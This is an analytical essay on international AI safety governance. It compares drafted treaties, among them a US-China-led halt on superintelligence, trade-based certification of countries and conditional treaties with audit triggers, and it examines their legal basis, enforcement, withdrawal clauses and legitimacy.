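The Chernobyl disaster shows that a state at fault may still cooperate. The Soviet Union at first said nothing about the reactor explosion of 26 April 1986, and Sweden detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, states including the Soviet Union adopted a convention that requires prompt notification of nuclear accidents with effects across borders. The convention was narrow. It filled a gap that the accident had exposed, and it did not limit how many reactors a country could build.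 Further denial was also pointless because other countries could measure the fallout, whereas an AI developer's government might find denial easier.

Fear can also produce bad rules, such as the Security Council's 2001 order against terrorism, which did not define terrorism. In June 2026, after a report that users could bypass safeguards on two Anthropic models, the American government told the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all users for 18 days. Biometric Update warns that broad pre-release requirements could also burden small developers and delay legitimate security research. It describes a narrower proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who would impose extra duties only on models that combine serious cyber ability with foreseeable exposure.

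Australia avoided some of this by holding a review before writing a law. But the review means its parliament will not consider the bill until 2027, when voters may care less and companies will have had more time to lobby. A government can reduce this conflict between speed and care by drafting rules before an incident.

The most worrying objection is that governments may not get a warning they can use. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Once people have copied such a model, no government or company can recall it. Nobody knows whether another incident will come before one whose harm is too large to repair. The 2026 incidents did little harm and were evidently too mild to persuade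 the United States to accept international rules.

A government persuaded by the next incident would still need a way to check what other states were doing. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews with developers' staff could provide some assurance with little preparation. Checks built into or attached to AI chips might reveal more, but in 2025 the group judged that states could probably get around them until researchers had made substantial progress.

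## Draft designs for an AI safety regime

A government that wanted an international agreement soon after an AI disaster could start from one of several that researchers have already drafted. Three of these drafts would make states comply in quite different ways. One would halt the most advanced AI development everywhere, if necessary by bombing data centres. Another would exclude countries with weak AI rules from part of world trade. Under the third, public testing institutes would judge when a model had become too dangerous to develop further. No government has adopted any of the drafts, and Washington and Beijing are discussing much more limited measures. But the drafts are detailed enough to check for legal and practical gaps.

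### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to control it. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

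The states that sign the treaty would authorise the regime, but most would have little say in running it. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would set policy and the budget, appoint the chief official and approve short-notice inspections. It would act by consensus, so each of the two would have a veto. It could also amend the treaty for every party. The other parties could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but the Council would not have to adopt their suggestions. The Council's members would fund the regular budget, so the other parties would not have to pay for the regime.

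A Coalition Technical Body would manage the regime from day to day. It would register chips, check how their owners use them and decide which research is too dangerous. Either Council member could veto its decisions. Its director-general could change a limit immediately if inaction would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Technical Body would also have to share everything it learns with the United States and China, because each would want to judge the other for itself.

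The limits on training use a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers perform while training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model without a special exemption. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, so the ban would cover models like some that already exist.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
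- Below 10²², developers need no permission.
- Further training of models that predate the treaty has a ceiling of 10²³.

Within 120 days, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips to declared sites that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster that size would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the ban, so small owners could not easily break the rules. But as researchers improve training methods, the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of about three each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations using one-ninth as much computing. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they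 are probably right that their limits would not last without these restrictions.

A party that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation, which is due within five days. If unsatisfied, it can ask the Executive Council to approve an inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours of approval. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for economic sanctions, or recommend force.

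This procedure would work much better against small members than against the two largest. The draft makes no exception to the consensus rule for a Council member under suspicion, so the United States or China could block both an inspection of its own data centres and a finding against itself. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

By default, members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-parties. Non-parties could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors can see how customers use them. The restriction gives non-parties a reason to join, and the threat is credible because so few companies make the chips. Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, complicates this because few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation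 Treaty but accepts nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

### The draft's case for force

Article XII of the draft allows "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any single party may take them on credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or is about to, whether or not that state has joined. The action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, must follow milder steps such as trade restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its purpose and the conditions on which it will stop, and may not annex territory or change the government. The Executive Council reviews the action but does not have to approve it beforehand. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

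Nobody can tell from outside whether a training run will produce superintelligence, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to create it. This makes the trigger measurable but very broad. A non-party that trained a large medical model would fall under the presumption, because only the Technical Body can grant exemptions.

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against other states, except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and so quickly that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". But Article 51 of the Charter makes that right depend on an armed attack, though many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen and leaves no time for any other response. A training run is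 several uncertain steps away from such an attack, since the run has to succeed, the model has to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and someone has to lose control of it or misuse it.

Scher and colleagues would answer that by the time an attack was visible, nobody could stop it. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but it does not describe current law. Israel made a similar argument in 1981 after bombing a reactor that it believed Iraq would use to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

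The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. These show that powerful states sometimes use force or sabotage against dangerous technology, but they do not provide a legal basis for doing so, because the Security Council authorised none of them. The treaty could not authorise such action against a non-party either, because a non-party would not have consented to it and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties.

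Most arms control treaties don't mention the possible use of force. Scher and colleagues prefer to include it because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written clause can limit what attackers do. Those limits would be useful, but governments can misuse a written permission, as Russia misused the Kosovo precedent. A safer version would require the Security Council's authorisation except in an extreme emergency. If the United States and China had already agreed on the threat, the only other members that could veto authorisation would be Britain, France and Russia.

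### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing standards through trade rather than force. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. To earn a certificate, a country would have to regulate its developers to an agreed standard, which might include licensing training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that carry them out and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

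National regulators would inspect their own firms, and the organisation's assessors would check the regulators. This is partly to protect secrets, since an international inspector who understood the best models could carry that knowledge to a rival. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to inspect their firms. The scheme leaves out military AI because Trager and colleagues expect progress there to be much slower.

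The idea comes from three existing regimes. In aviation, a UN agency writes safety standards and audits whether each country's regulator can apply them. The United States also assesses foreign regulators itself, and if a country's regulator fails, airlines from that country may not add flights to American airports. Countries that fall short can get help. After Kyrgyzstan did poorly in a 2016 audit, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States came to help.

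In shipping, the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, writes the rules, while port officials inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. They apply the same rules to ships from countries that have not joined, so a shipowner gains little by registering in one. This is lawful because a state may set conditions for entering its ports. The Financial Action Task Force is a similar model in finance, where its lists work through access to banks.

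For AI, certified states would refuse to sell chips to uncertified ones and refuse imports developed with AI from those countries. In the stronger version, a state must enforce these restrictions to keep its own certificate. This largely solves the usual problem of members leaving enforcement to each other, because a state that kept trading with outsiders would face the same restrictions itself. The requirement also makes the penalty credible in Barrett's sense. But if a large market left, the others would lose more by refusing to trade with it than by abandoning the rule, and Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could unravel the agreement.

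Their evidence that such regimes work is encouraging but weak. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even as passenger numbers grew sharply, but engines and navigation also improved. The share of countries complying with the financial task force's standards rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but this does not show that criminals laundered less money.

The import ban would be difficult to apply. A port official can examine a ship's hull, but can't tell by examining a car whether its engineers used an uncertified AI model. The ban on chip exports would be easier to enforce, so it would probably account for most of the two bans' effect.

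World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to discriminate between one another's goods, but allow measures necessary to protect life or health if these are not arbitrary or a disguised form of protectionism. Trager and colleagues think that the restrictions they propose would qualify for this exception.

A WTO dispute over shrimp supports the use of trade restrictions tied to certification. To protect sea turtles, the United States certified countries whose fishing fleets used suitable nets and refused shrimp from the others. In 1998 the WTO's appeals judges accepted the aim but ruled against the method, because American officials had required other countries to copy the American programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then accepted any programme of comparable effectiveness and offered talks more widely. Malaysia challenged the revised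 rules and lost. An AI certificate would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge if countries could earn it with different kinds of regulation, as Trager and colleagues intend, and if every country had a fair chance to negotiate.

They also cite the exception for essential security interests, but it covers only certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could check whether such an emergency existed. A binding Security Council resolution would give states a stronger defence, because trade law exempts measures taken to meet their obligations under the UN Charter to keep the peace.

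Trager and colleagues leave open who would authorise the organisation. They doubt that it should be a UN agency, because the great powers disagree about AI more than they do about aviation. It could instead be a private non-profit body, like the one that manages internet domain names, or a partnership between governments and companies. Its board, like the IAEA's, would reserve seats for the states that were most advanced at the time, but would also represent other states. They add that a club of like-minded states could start sooner, but would have less legitimacy among other states, which would be less likely to follow its standards.

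### Triggers inside a treaty

An accident can push governments into negotiating a treaty, but governments can also agree beforehand on a treaty with a trigger, a condition that activates duties they have already accepted. The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal worked like this. A trigger lets governments settle what they will do before they know whom it will hurt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a treaty with two such triggers.

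A training run that exceeds a set amount of computing would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and risk management. If the auditors found that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the developer would have to stop developing it. Public AI safety institutes, such as those of Britain and the United States, would choose the threshold and judge the risk. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used, so that developers could not easily hide a large run. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

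Using both compute and capability triggers makes sense. Officials can estimate the amount of computing before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A model's capabilities are a better guide, but testers cannot measure them until training is at least partly complete.

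Scholefield and colleagues are less clear about who could order a halt. Their summary gives an international network of institutes the authority to pause development, but in their detailed recommendations the institutes judge whether a model is too dangerous and governments order the pause. The two versions could lead to different results if an American institute judged a Chinese model too dangerous. This might seldom happen, however, because security rules may prevent institutes from closely examining foreign models. Each institute would then judge its own country's models and accept the others' results, which would give every government a reason to want a lenient institute. When the proposal appeared, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

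The recommendations include no way for a developer to appeal against a finding, or for another state to challenge a favourable one. Disputes would be likely because the tests are still crude. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it does badly on a test of that dangerous ability, but is not necessarily dangerous if it does well. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon.

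A review procedure could borrow from the superintelligence draft, in which urgent changes expire after thirty days. An institute would order a temporary pause, and experts from several other countries' institutes would have a month to confirm or lift it. Any party could also ask them to re-examine a model that its home institute had passed. Pausing before the review would delay a careful developer by some weeks, but a dangerous training run might otherwise finish first. The time limit would make it harder to use the procedure just to slow a competitor down. The reviewers would still need access to the model, which its home government might refuse.

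Settling who has to prove what would also help. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could require a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the risk is below a stated level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model, so a number in the treaty would look more exact than it was.

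### Joining with a way out

Governments may hesitate to sign any of these agreements if they cannot leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an agreement between NATO's members and China to limit computing might end, assuming that some capable states remain outside it. The paper recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events made this necessary.

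A right to withdraw makes joining less risky. Governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and one that cannot leave lawfully may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Finke worries particularly that an outsider might catch up while the members hold back. The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider got enough chips and began to build, members could give notice and be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. In a sample of 86 international agreements, most had longer notice periods.

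The same clause makes it easier for states to leave when staying is most inconvenient. The United States used a clause about extraordinary events to leave its 1972 missile defence treaty with Moscow in 2002. North Korea used one in 2003 to announce that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many states do not recognise its withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, allowed no exit for about 14 years and then required two years' notice. It held for those 14 years, until Japan left. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if no outsider were close to building frontier AI.

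If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would usually bar states from leaving, but it sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. An outsider's sudden lead in AI might count as such a change, though negotiators who had discussed the danger could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it.

Four months' notice gives little protection against a departing member that already has its own chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, based on the performance that Scher and colleagues assume for sixteen of these chips. The other members could prepare during the notice period but would have almost no time to react after it ended. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the Executive Council cap annual world chip production. Members also need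 the Council's consent to sell one another chipmaking machines, since a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

A fixed term has a similar weakness, because developers who expected the limit to end after five years could spend the fifth preparing enormous training runs. Finke concedes this, and presents the fixed term partly as a stopgap while experts work out better conditions. None of the eight older agreements in the paper set criteria for deciding that the danger had passed, so the new organisation would have little to copy.

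### A non-party trains a banned model

Suppose a country that has joined no agreement owns 10,000 H100s, worth about $300 million at 2025 prices. Its government starts a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in the superintelligence draft. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take about twelve days.

Under the draft, American and Chinese intelligence services would probably know about the data centre, since they can already find sites of this size. Members would have stopped selling the country chips, but it already has enough. Members could impose economic sanctions immediately, but these would have little effect within twelve days. They could not demand an inspection, because the country never agreed to one. To destroy or seize the chips lawfully, they would need the country's consent or the Security Council's authorisation. The Council took almost four months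 to authorise force over Kuwait. Unless it acted far faster this time, members would have to either strike unlawfully or let the country finish the model.

Certification would do even less to stop this run. The country has no certificate, so certified states already refuse to send it chips and may refuse some of its goods. They need no outside approval if their restrictions comply with trade law. But the scheme does not cover a model that the government builds for its armed forces. If other non-parties supplied more chips by sea, members would need either the consent of the flag states or a Security Council resolution to stop the ships. Only a binding resolution could oblige those suppliers to stop supplying chips.

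The conditional treaty has no rule for non-parties. If a non-party rented computing for a training run from a company in a member state, the company would report the run and its government could cut off access. If the non-party used its own chips, it could ignore the institutes. Members could publish a warning and ask the Security Council to require an audit.

| | Superintelligence draft | Certification | Conditional treaty |
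|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises | The states that sign | Undecided; trade bans rest on national laws | The states that sign |
| Who manages | Technical Body, under American and Chinese vetoes | International AI Organization and national regulators | AI safety institutes |
| Who enforces, against whom | Any party, against members and non-parties | Certified states, against uncertified ones | Each party, against developers on its territory |
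| What sets enforcement off | Breach of the limits, or credible evidence of a banned project | Lack or loss of a certificate | A finding of unacceptable risk |
| What members can do about the non-party alone | Refuse chips and trade | Refuse chips and some goods | Cut off rented computing |
| What needs the Security Council | Strikes and seizures | Binding other suppliers | Any duty on the non-party |

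All three designs would work better if they were applied before the country had its chips. Certification and the superintelligence draft could keep it from getting them, and the draft would also have members track down chips that owners already have.

### Rule by two powers

The superintelligence draft would give two governments control over a technology that everyone uses. Kenya or Brazil, for example, could join the treaty and then have no vote when the United States and China rewrote it. American and Chinese inspectors could refuse a training run in Nairobi, while their own governments could veto inspections at home. The Caribbean states on the first financial blacklist had a similar complaint about rules that others wrote, even though they faced no threat of bombing. The arrangement also fits badly with Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which requires the continuing consent of democracies,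 because many would join under pressure from the two powers and such consent counts for little.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while a joint pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. A small Council can also change the limits quickly as the technology develops. They expect the Council to admit other states with significant power or influence over AI, but leave the choice of states to negotiation.

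The reply is convincing about why both powers must belong, but not about why they should govern alone. Scher and colleagues say their Council emulates the IAEA's Board, but that Board is far larger and none of its members has a veto. The UN Security Council, whose permanent members have vetoes but still need other members' votes, is a closer model for a compromise.

An AI council could follow the same rule, with vetoes for the United States and China and a majority that included states without frontier developers. Either power could then block a change to the treaty, but the two could not impose one without other states' support. Decisions would take longer, though the director-general's thirty-day powers would cover emergencies. The United States and China might refuse to share control, and even if they agreed, each could block a finding against itself.
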